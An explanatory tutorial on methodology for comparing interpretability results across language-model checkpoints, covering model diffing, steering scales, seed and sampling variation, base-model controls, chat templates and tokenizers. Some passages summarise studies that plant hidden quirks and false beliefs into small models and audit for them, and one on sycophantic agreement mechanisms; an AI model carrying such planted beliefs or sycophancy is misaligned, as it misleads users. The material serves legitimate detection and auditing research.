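# How to compare interpretability results across model checkpoints

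## What a comparison between checkpoints measures

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It may be a model at some step of its training, a base model, a fine-tuned version of that base model (one trained further for some purpose), or a separately trained model. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside models, and they often run one method on two or more checkpoints and report how the internals differ. When the checkpoints are a base model and its fine-tuned version, they call this model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that model diffing is appealing because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change the model less, and a limited change should be easier to understand than a whole model.

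In a typical comparison, a researcher fine-tunes a base model to call software functions, graphs which internal features tend to be active together in each version, and attributes the differences between the graphs to the fine-tuning. This assumes that a second run of the same training would have given a similar result, as Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. The researcher has also used only one batch of texts, one tool, one set of cutoffs and one machine, and changing any of these can change the graphs.

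### Some vocabulary

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list at one place in the model, for one token of one text. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The activation after layer 14 is therefore the token's starting numbers plus everything the first 14 layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this running total the residual stream. Activations change with the text, even though the model's weights stay fixed while it runs.

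Single entries in an activation are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (such as "is written in French") than its activations have entries by storing them as overlapping directions. Researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network, to separate these directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero ones. Training produces a *feature dictionary*, a set of directions for describing activations.

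To train a *linear probe*, a researcher chooses a property, such as the latitude of a city in the text, and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts it from the activations. A good fit shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) therefore puts a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

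A *circuit* is a part of the model's computation that a researcher considers responsible for some behaviour. It is drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator. Training uses random numbers to set, for example, the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added weights, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds end in different checkpoints.

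### Where a difference can come from

We can write a reported statistic as T(M; c, x, e), where M is the model and T can be an accuracy, a count of features or a whole graph. The settings c are all the choices in the method, including the layer, feature dictionary, thresholds and fitting procedure. The test inputs x are the fixed texts and token positions at which the researcher reads activations, and e is the computing environment (hardware and software versions). Together, c, x and e make up the *instrument*.

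A comparison sets T(M₁; c₁, x₁, e₁) beside T(M₂; c₂, x₂, e₂), and a difference between the two can come from any of the four arguments. A difference that comes from the instrument and not from the models' computations is a *method artefact*. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make the same point about circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describing each circuit as "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" and not solely a product of the model. When they reran circuit discovery on three small models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), both redrawing the data and changing the settings produced substantially different circuits.

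For the settings slot, the cleanest example is the one Minder and colleagues worked out on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They used a crosscoder, a feature dictionary fitted to both models at once, in which every feature has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base model's direction has shrunk to zero length, the natural reading is that chat training created the feature. But the standard training penalty charges for the length of each direction, so it can push the base direction to zero even when the feature is there in the base model. It can also let other features in the dictionary do the same work for the base model. Of the 3,176 features that looked new in the chat model, most failed a direct check of whether the base model's activations really lacked them. A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, trained on the same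 two models, largely avoided the problem. The models had not changed at all between those two readings. (The main experiments cover a middle layer of small models, and Minder and colleagues do not claim more.)

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a similar result with quite different tools. It studies model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk. It uses activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For a quirk about Italian food, the scores were roughly constant across training variants when the oracle read each model's activations alone. When the oracle read the difference between each model's activations and those of a reference model, the same variants scored very differently. A researcher with only the first set of scores would conclude that the training method hardly matters.

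### Equal settings can favour one model

Comparing checkpoints requires holding c, x and e equal so that only M differs. This is not enough, because the same number can mean different things in two models.

In a steering experiment, a researcher adds a direction for some concept, such as Paris, to a model's activations and measures how far the output shifts towards it. If every checkpoint gets the same coefficient on that direction, differences in the result can come from how hard each model was pushed. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 checkpoints from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With one raw coefficient and one fixed layer, the effect rose steadily through the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looked like an ability that emerges with size. But the length of the raw direction, as a fraction of the activation it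 was added to, varied from 0.12 to 0.27 across models with no clean dependence on size, so the same coefficient pushed some models more than twice as hard as others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's size because one fixed value could be negligible at one place and overwhelming at another.

Rescaling the push only partly fixes the comparison, because the effect also depends on the layer and rises and then falls as the push gets stronger. If one model peaks at a low strength and another at a high one, any single strength favours one of them. At a hand-picked layer and strength, even with the push rescaled, the share of concepts that Wu and colleagues could steer was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest of the five Qwen3 models to the largest, which looks like a sharp decline. When they chose the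 layer and strength for each model on some concepts and scored it on others, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The selection procedures differ, so the individual values can't be compared directly, but the sharp decline no longer appears. There is also no clear rise, since the fitted slope was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues note that this interval still allows for a moderate trend.

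The same setting can produce different conditions in different checkpoints, so "we used the same settings" is an incomplete description. The condition that a setting produces in a given model is its *operating point*, such as the strength of a steering vector relative to the activations or the number of features that a threshold leaves active. A description of a *matched configuration* has to specify whether the settings or the operating points are equal.

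### What would change on a second try

Even if the instrument measures both models equally well, some of the gap between them may be due to chance. A researcher can find out how much by repeating different parts of the work.

Recomputing with the same weights, settings and texts in another computing environment exposes *numerical variation*, which people tend to assume is zero. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports retraining a sparse autoencoder with the same seed after a change of environment. The result was not bit-for-bit identical, though the quantities of interest stayed within 1.8 percentage points. The retrained version also drew a different sample of features for evaluation, so the differences in those quantities may not come from arithmetic alone.

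*Sampling variation* appears when the researcher keeps the same model but draws new data. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an automated pipeline described the same feature of Apertus-8B, an open model, from five draws of text. It described the feature as "Biographical information, often including names" from one draw and as specific names, places or technical terms from another. One of the scores for how well the description fits ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. If two of those draws had come from different checkpoints, the feature would have seemed to change its meaning.

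*Rerun variation* is how much the scores differ when the model is trained again with a new seed and nothing else changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares measuring it to measuring one object twice with a ruler before claiming that two objects differ in length. In that paper, the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The rerun variation was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report.

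These sources of variation combine, because a retrained model also needs a fresh evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) separates them for a behavioural measurement, the sorting of problems by how hard a model finds them. Two sortings from separately trained models overlapped by 0.751 (the shared problems as a fraction of all problems in either set). Two sortings from the same checkpoint, with only the sampled answers redrawn, overlapped by 0.798. So about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs (one minus the overlap) was present without any retraining. Using four times as many samples per problem cut the disagreement on a single checkpoint from 0.20 to 0.12, though only one pair of training runs was available for comparison in the larger test. Sampling contributed more in this paper and retraining contributed more in the other paper, and there is no reason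 to expect a universal ratio, so a comparison has to measure both.

A *substantive difference* is a gap between the models that the recipe produces consistently across all these repetitions. It is hard to say in advance how much substantive difference to expect between a single pair of checkpoints. Barez and colleagues cite work in which most training runs developed similarly, with capabilities emerging at similar stages, but a few differed substantially. Someone with only one run cannot tell whether it is typical.

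When a smaller model shows no effect, the effect may be absent, or the measurement may be too noisy to detect it. Until we know which, the result is a *non-detection*, which leaves open whether the models differ. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* set its rule for deciding between these explanations for its smaller model before anyone examined the data.

### The Qwen3-1.7B study

The study by Chen and colleagues, from October 2026, will serve as a running example, because it takes a standard before-and-after comparison and repeats nearly every part of it. The base model is Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it further on function calling, that is, on writing correct requests to software tools, in three ways:

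- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate correct examples, here 900 of them over 29 training steps. It adjusts only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.37% of the model, by a technique called LoRA.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. There were 398 pairs, and the same LoRA set-up, read after 12, 29 and 60 steps.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning: the model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. These runs changed all the weights, over 100 to 300 steps.

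Each method has several runs. The four main SFT runs differ only in seed, which here sets both the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The GRPO runs are less closely matched, since they also differ in step count and one uses a modified reward.

Chen and colleagues build the graph from 500 passages of the Pile, a public collection of general text. For each passage, they take the activation at the last token after layer 14 and after layer 22, and encode each with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features and keeps the 50 strongest. They then multiply the strength of every active layer-14 feature by the strength of every active layer-22 feature. Each passage gives at most 2,500 products, and they keep the largest 2,000. They average these products over the 500 passages to get the edge weights, and keep the 10,000 heaviest edges out of roughly a billion possible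 pairs. An edge therefore means that two features tend to be strong on the same texts, not that one causes the other.

Both autoencoders were fitted only to the base model, and Chen and colleagues apply them unchanged to every checkpoint. Each feature number therefore refers to the same direction in every model, and an edge connects the same pair of features in every graph. In the notation above, c is the dictionaries, the two layers and the cutoffs, x is the last token of each of the 500 passages, and e is the type of GPU. The study keeps e fixed within each comparison because identical weights gave slightly different graphs on different types of GPU. This is one preprint, and its full protocol covers one small model, one SFT recipe and general text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the ranking of training methods sometimes changed with the base model, so it is safer to reuse the set-up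 on other models than to assume the numbers will hold for them.

To compare two graphs, Chen and colleagues use *edge Jaccard*, the number of edges the graphs share divided by the number of edges in either. *Displacement* is one minus that. Because both graphs have the same size N, the measure converts easily into a count. Suppose s edges of the first graph are missing from the second. The second then has s edges of its own, the graphs share N − s, and the edges in either number N + s:

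Suppose an analysis selects N components at each of two checkpoints, and s of the components selected at the first checkpoint are replaced by others at the second. The two sets share N − s components and contain N + s distinct components in total, so their Jaccard similarity is J = (N − s) / (N + s). The displacement is D = 1 − J = 2s / (N + s), so the number of replaced components is s = N·D / (2 − D).

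The distance between the base model and an SFT run is about 0.06, which with N = 10,000 is 600 / 1.94, or about 309 swapped edges. Two SFT runs that differ only in their seed are about 0.036 apart, which is 360 / 1.964, or about 183 swapped edges. A distance of 0.06 means that about 3% of the edges changed, not 6%, because each swap removes one edge and adds another, and both count toward the Jaccard distance. The measure also ignores edge weight, so an edge that drops from rank 9,999 to rank 10,001 counts as much as one that disappears.

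## Choosing the checkpoints and deciding what to hold equal

A displacement of 0.06 supports the claim that the strongest co-activations in Qwen3-1.7B changed after fine-tuning, but it does not show that the model now calls functions by a different mechanism. A claim about mechanism needs other evidence and often other checkpoints, so it helps to write the claim down before choosing checkpoints. This can be hard because the terms vary in meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers. For example, "the circuit changed" might mean that a search algorithm now picks out different components, or that removing the same components now harms the model's performance differently.

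The level of description also matters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing individual circuits is ill-defined. It proposes calling two interpretations equivalent when approximately the same set of networks could implement each. Under this definition, a simpler interpretation has more possible implementations. Many networks fit the description "it copies the earlier name", so two checkpoints can both fit it and have little else in common.

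### What two models could have in common

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a researcher studying Pythia-14M, a tiny open model with six layers and four attention heads per layer. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researcher concludes that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. There is basically no reason to expect a retrained Pythia-14M to use the same two heads, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so any finding that generalizes has to be about something other than the head numbers.

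Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which such a finding might carry over to another model:

| Axis | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have heads that link adjectives to nouns |
| Developmental | When the components appear | The heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens of training |
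| Positional | Where the components sit | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How the components connect to others | The heads sit one layer after heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum. It is hard to call two components the same mechanism if they don't do the same job, but components that do the same job may sit in different layers or appear at different times. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, do well on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has tested.

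In the same paper, Trott tests two of the axes on a simple case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Trott measured Pythia models of four sizes (14 to 410 million parameters), with nine seeds each, at 16 points in training. Each head's score was its average attention from each token to the one before it. These heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and the curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95, though the larger ones developed these heads earlier and more sharply.

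Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which Trott wrote with Pamela Rivière, found the same pattern for heads that help the model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Models trained from different seeds followed similar paths through training, but the key heads were in different layers. So if a paper reports that a mechanism "moved" from layer 3 to layer 4 between two separately trained models, a different seed alone might have produced the same shift.

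Both studies cover small models from one family, and they share an author. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. When Trott divided each head's score by a token's attention to itself, the developmental findings held but the positional ones did not.

### Which checkpoints to compare

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes most circuit analysis for looking at a single checkpoint, which leaves it unknown whether a circuit found in GPT-2 Small also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in another seed, or earlier in training. Adding a checkpoint helps only if comparing the two can test the claim being made.

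In a parent-and-descendant comparison, one checkpoint is the starting point for training the other. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's heads and layers, so their numbers mostly still correspond. A researcher can attribute differences between the two checkpoints to all the training between the two saves, which includes the data, the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the training method.

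It matters which ancestor serves as the parent. Chen and colleagues also looked at the Tulu 3 models, a public series that starts from Llama-3.1-8B and applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Measured against the original base model, the graphs of the later checkpoints have an edge Jaccard of only 0.60 to 0.67. Someone who compared just the first and last checkpoints might describe this as the effect of reinforcement learning. But the two reinforcement-learning checkpoints score 0.958 and 0.906 against the DPO model they came from, so most of the change was there before reinforcement learning began. (There is one public checkpoint per stage, so it isn't clear how much of any step is run-to-run noise.)

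Fine-tuning on a narrow topic is also a poor stand-in for ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), another paper led by Minder, studied 33 models trained on things like false facts about baking. The average difference in activations between each model and its parent, taken over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, was enough to reveal the topic. An AI agent given these differences and five queries to the models identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 queries. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. The SFT runs on Qwen3-1.7B were also narrow, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be detecting such a trace.

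**Sibling checkpoints**, which are trained from the same parent, allow a comparison between training methods if the rest of the recipe is the same, which is rarely quite true. The SFT and DPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B share a parent, LoRA set-up, number of steps (29) and effective batch size. SFT moved the graph 1.8 times as far as DPO on average. However, the SFT learning rate was ten times higher, and only the SFT runs used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). DPO's lower learning rate would tend to shrink its displacement by itself. The comparison is therefore between two standard recipes, and Chen and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the training objective alone.

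**Steps of one run.** Comparing checkpoints from different steps of one run shows when something appears and whether it grows with training. DPO's average displacement was 0.0327 after 12 steps, 0.0329 after 29 and 0.0342 after 60, so five times as much training did not appear to move the graph much further. It is best to take all the checkpoints from a single run. The 12-step DPO checkpoints came from separate runs, and the longer runs did not reproduce them exactly despite using the same seeds, so Chen and colleagues treat the three step counts as separate experiments.

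**Separately trained models.** Comparing these models suits claims about generality, such as whether models of several sizes all develop a mechanism. It is the weakest pairing for attributing a difference to training, because architecture, data and initial weights may all differ. Model families like Pythia help by holding the data fixed while size varies.

### The base model is a required control

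The base model belongs in the study even when the question is only about the trained one. A statistic that Chen and colleagues computed on their graphs shows why. For every layer-22 feature, they added up the weights of its incoming edges. In the graph for the model trained with GRPO, the top 1% of these features (about 22 of 2,225) receive 42.9% of all the incoming weight. To find out whether that is a lot, they ran a permutation test on the base graph, keeping every edge in place and shuffling the weights among the edges 3,000 times. The top 1%'s share in the shuffled graphs averaged 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

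The share is 42.7% in the base model, which had no reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, a researcher would see only that the GRPO checkpoint's share is far above chance, and could easily report that reinforcement learning concentrates the model's computation in a few hubs. The permutation test shows whether the concentration exceeds what random placement of the weights would give, but not where it came from.

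The remedy is to credit training only with the change from the base:

ΔT = T(M_post; c, x, e) − T(M_base; c, x, e)

where c, x and e are the same in both terms. For GRPO this comes to 0.2 percentage points. For SFT it is −1.1 points, from 42.7% to 41.6%.

The control gives similar results elsewhere. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally weight is spread across features. It is 0 when every feature receives the same weight and approaches 1 when one feature receives everything. The Qwen base scores 0.728, and five post-trained versions are all within 0.005 of it. The Tulu 3 checkpoints are within 0.009 of their base. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B differs more from its base, by 0.035, but part of the difference may arise because Chen and colleagues tested it on plain text without its usual chat formatting.

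Models with a small ΔT can still differ internally, because a statistic can stay nearly the same while the components behind it change. The Tulu 3 graphs have nearly the same Gini coefficient as the base graph, but they have lost many of its edges, as the low Jaccard values show.

The control also can't prove that the base model lacks something, because a feature can look new when it isn't, as the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B showed. Barez and colleagues add that the fine-tuned model may not use such a feature. Trying to reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour from the base model can give stronger evidence. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) constructs the difference between a base model and its reasoning-trained version from interpretable components, and measures how much of the trained model's performance this recovers. High recovery suggests that the components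 capture what training added, while low recovery means the trained model has probably learned something they can't express.

### Matching behaviour

Two checkpoints may differ internally only because one shows the studied behaviour more often. If one model mentions submarines in every answer about war and another does so in a third of them, we would expect the first to be easier to interpret, whatever the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* addresses this by matching the models' behaviour before comparing them.

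The team planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these used SFT on chat transcripts that show the quirk, SFT on synthetic documents that describe it, or DPO, each applied after the model's normal training, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, "integrated DPO", added the quirk to the preference data used in the model's normal training.

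They then measured how often each model showed its quirk on a fixed set of prompts that should trigger it, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the quirk rates matched. On held-out prompts, nearly all the variants came within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO version. The exceptions were the models from OLMo, an open family with public training data, that learned the cake facts from synthetic documents. Their rates were slightly below that range.

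The interpretability scores still varied widely. Integrated DPO was usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and with steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods was mostly inconsistent across quirks. Switching the base model from OLMo2-1B to Gemma 3 1B also changed the ranking in some cases, particularly for the cake quirk. Submarine models trained on regenerated synthetic data scored consistently lower than the originals at the same rate of quirky behaviour. So a ranking of training methods from one base model and one quirk is weak evidence about the ranking for another base model or quirk.

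To check whether the differences between methods were due to luck, the team retrained the cake models with the training data in two new orders. For almost every method, the three versions scored about the same. This is reassuring, but the cake quirk was generally hard to detect, and when most scores are low, they have little room to differ between runs. The team did not have the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks.

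They also varied the reference model. In *ancestor* comparison, each model is compared with the checkpoint from before the DPO stage, so the difference includes the effects of both the quirk and ordinary DPO. In *sibling* comparison, the reference has been through a rerun of ordinary DPO without the quirk. Much of the shared training should then cancel out, but the difference also includes variation between the two runs. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference. The logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, gave widely different results depending on the reference. A paper that compares activations should therefore name its reference checkpoint and ideally report results for both kinds.

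Behavioural matching may also explain why two papers disagree about the effect of mixing unrelated text into the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that this made the planted topic much harder to detect, sometimes with only one part unrelated text to ten parts relevant. Some of those models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well. When *The Model Organism Lottery* held behaviour equal and mixed in as much unrelated data as relevant data, activation-oracle accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Weaker learning may account for some of the effect in the first paper, but this is only a guess, because the two papers used different quirks, methods and mixtures.

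Checkpoints matched on one measure can still differ on others. The team had to exclude the submarine models trained on synthetic documents because even after matching, an AI investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers. All of this work used models of about one billion parameters with benign quirks.

### Three meanings of "matched"

The instrument has to be the same for every checkpoint, and papers use "the same" in at least three senses.

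**The same nominal setting** means the same number in each model's configuration file, such as layer 14, a coefficient of 8, or the top 10,000 edges. Its great advantage is that the researcher can't adjust the setting for one model until it gives the expected answer. It is also easy to reproduce. It may be enough for comparing a parent with a lightly fine-tuned descendant, because their activations are usually on a similar scale.

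Holding the steering coefficient equal can fail badly across model families. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered a Llama model with coefficients from 8 to 14 and a Gemma model with coefficients from 200 to 1,200. The paper attributes this gap mainly to the two feature dictionaries using different conventions for the length of a feature's direction. But the steering formula already divides by that length, so each coefficient is the length of the vector added to the activations. A likelier explanation is that Gemma's activations are much larger. Reporting the typical activation size next to the coefficient would show whether this is right.

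**The same operating point** means, for steering, the same strength relative to the activations, which *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) defines as

η = |α| · m / r

where α is the coefficient, m is the average length of the steering vectors at that layer and r is the typical size of the activations there. If the vectors have length 45 and the activations have size 300, a coefficient of 1 gives η = 0.15, a push of 15%. The paper reports both α and η for the settings it selects.

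Papers differ on when this conversion is necessary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the absolute size of the push to compare layers within one model, and the relative size only to compare models. *How Far Can You Steer?* treats raw coefficients as incomparable across layers too, because activations change in size with depth. Both approaches are defensible, since the first holds the length of the added vector equal across layers and the second holds its length equal relative to the activations.

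Activation size isn't always the right scale for steering strength, either. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with directions for emotions such as fear, the activations had average sizes of about 244 to 391 and the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. A push equal to the full size of the activation would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper expected it to produce broken text. A smaller fraction would avoid this, but the same fraction can be ordinary for one model and extreme for another, depending on how far the concept naturally moves the activations. Some methods also have no equivalent strength setting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* could put four methods on one relative scale, but not the baselines that rotate or interpolate activations.

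For layers, the operating point is usually relative depth. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked at which texts have the most similar activations at each layer of 24 open models. These neighbourhoods changed from layer to layer within a model but were approximately shared between corresponding layers of different models, as if the same sequence had been stretched or squeezed. So Chen and colleagues read Qwen3-1.7B at layers 14 and 22 and Llama-3.1-8B at layers 16 and 25, which are about 50% and 79% of the way through each model. Trott's seeds show that relative depth is only approximate for any particular component. The number of active features is also an operating point, and it depends on how the dictionary enforces sparsity.

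**The same tuning effort** means searching equally hard for each model's best settings. This is fairest when the claim is about what a method can achieve, since settings tuned on one model tend to favor that model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does something like this by searching for the strongest steering that still gives coherent text from each model.

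Effort is hard to measure. Machine learning researchers have argued about this for years when comparing optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argued that such comparisons depend on the tuning protocol. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) went further and treated the protocol as part of the algorithm, but conceded that the effort spent developing a method is nearly impossible to quantify. For example, a tuning budget doesn't count the thousand variants a researcher may have tried before settling on a "default".

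*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives some idea of how much tuning a comparison needs, though it covers algorithms that learn to control agents, not interpretability. Searches often found good settings long before the ranking of the algorithms became stable, and the paper suggests 25 to 50 trials per algorithm as a practical compromise. Settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of cases, or 83% with outliers removed, so rerunning with new seeds does not make up for unequal tuning.

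The right sense of "equal" depends on the claim. "The same push has a bigger effect in model B" calls for equal operating points, while "model B can be steered as well as model A" calls for equal tuning, with the settings chosen on different data from those used for the final score. In either case, the paper should report the nominal settings, because nobody can reproduce the work without them.

When the nominal setting and the operating point give different answers, it is best to report both. Chen and colleagues had to do this for the Llama dictionaries, which expect activations rescaled by a fixed amount for each layer. A direct call to the software skips the rescaling, so the same dictionary, layers and cutoffs can produce two different conditions. When they ran the Tulu 3 comparison both ways, the edge Jaccard between the base model and the SFT checkpoint was 0.669 without rescaling and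 0.697 with it. The base model's Gini coefficient was 0.780 without rescaling and 0.815 with it. The later stages agreed to within 0.001, and SFT remained the largest step under either condition. The operating point therefore somewhat affects the size of the SFT step but not the order of the stages.

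## Fixing the test inputs and their sampling

Chen and colleagues measured their displacement of 0.06 at one token in each of 500 passages from the Pile. Repeating the procedure on Wikipedia, at every token, or with each passage formatted as a chat message would measure something different, even with the same dictionaries and cutoffs.

### Which texts, how many, and which tokens

Chen and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient for how often each feature fires. For the base model, it was 0.683 on the Pile and 0.840 on worked solutions to school maths problems. The GRPO checkpoint differed from the base model by less than 1% on either corpus. So anyone who compared a base model's value from a paper that used web text with a trained model's value from a paper that used maths would mistake the difference between the corpora for a large effect of training.

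The corpus also limits which features a researcher can compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues searched the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub for texts that activate features of Pythia-160M. They found such texts for 258 features, but only 190 of these fired in all four corpora. A feature that seems to be missing from a checkpoint may be present but not fire on the chosen texts.

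Sampling more texts makes it possible to detect rarer features. In the Qwen3-1.7B graphs, each passage activates 50 of 32,768 features per layer, so 500 passages give 25,000 activations per layer, or about 0.76 per feature. Common features account for most of these activations. For example, one feature for numbers, whitespace and markup fires on 62% of tokens. The graph therefore mostly describes common features, and training could change a rare one completely without changing the displacement.

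Training can change a model more at some tokens than at others, so the choice of token positions matters. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. When they used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came as close to the chat model's as when they restored the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly closer. Plain web text doesn't contain template tokens, so a comparison that uses only web text can miss much of what chat training changed.

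The result can also depend on which token position is read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the average activation difference between Qwen3-1.7B and its base pointed, at the second token, to seven Chinese words related to chat training, and to none at the other early positions. Without the training data, it is hard to say whether those seven words mean anything. But someone who read only the second token would report a trace, unlike someone who read only the third.

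### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed set of markers and role labels that software adds around each message before passing it to a chat model. Base models usually get plain text, so comparisons between a base model and its chat version often vary both the weights and the input format.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the two for eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to describe themselves, and an AI judge marked which answers contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim of experience ("I feel"):

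| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows. It shows 41 percentage points more disclaimers, but 17 of those points appear with no change in the weights. For claims of experience, the format reverses the direction. Tuning seems to suppress them if the tuned model gets its template, and to nearly triple them if it doesn't. Activations in the middle layer behaved similarly: on plain text, the tuned models' average activation lay only 38% of the way from the base model's to the templated one's. (This is a single-author preprint, and Maczan treats the activation result as supporting evidence only.)

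Maczan did not run base models with the template, so we can't tell how much the template alone would have changed them. That condition is awkward to run. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B's base model produce gibberish, so the paper used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned one. It acknowledged that the resulting gap between the models mixes the effects of post-training and template handling.

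The base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B ship with different templates, so using each model's own template would give them different inputs. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) therefore applied the tuned model's template to both. It read their next-token scores instead of generating text, because base models don't emit the marker that ends a turn and so run on to the length limit.

It is simpler to drop the chat template from both models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which predicts whether two models are related, was 1–3% more accurate when it gave chat models plain prompts, and it recommends this as the fairer comparison with base models. This is good evidence for using plain prompts to trace ancestry. They are a worse choice for claims about how a chat model behaves in use, because its prompts then rarely come without the template.

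The wording of the prompts needs matching too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied the attention heads involved when Llama-3.1-8B goes along with a user's opinion. The base model was given plain completion prompts without pronouns, so the paper also ran the tuned model on pronoun-free wording, but kept its template. With this wording, the two models shared nine of their ten strongest late-layer heads and seven of their ten strongest early-layer heads, which suggests the mechanism existed before tuning. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), but it's unclear how much of that comes from tuning, because the template still differed and picking the heads by their strength in the tuned model favours that model.

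### Tokenizers

A base model and its descendants usually split text in nearly the same way, apart from added template tokens, but separately trained models often don't. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so the tenth token of a passage can be a different word in each model. Cutting passages at 64 tokens, as Chen and colleagues did, would then end them at different words, and the last token would no longer mark the same place in the text.

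*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) aligns two models' token sequences by stepping through them together. If the next token in each sequence decodes to the same text, the positions match. If not, the algorithm adds tokens from either sequence until the decoded texts agree. This worked more than 99% of the time on 1,000 texts for two pairs of models. *SharedSAE* (2026) does the same for four models at once and reads each model at the last token of the matched stretch, which left 91% to 93% of each model's tokens usable. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share and pools the activations between them.

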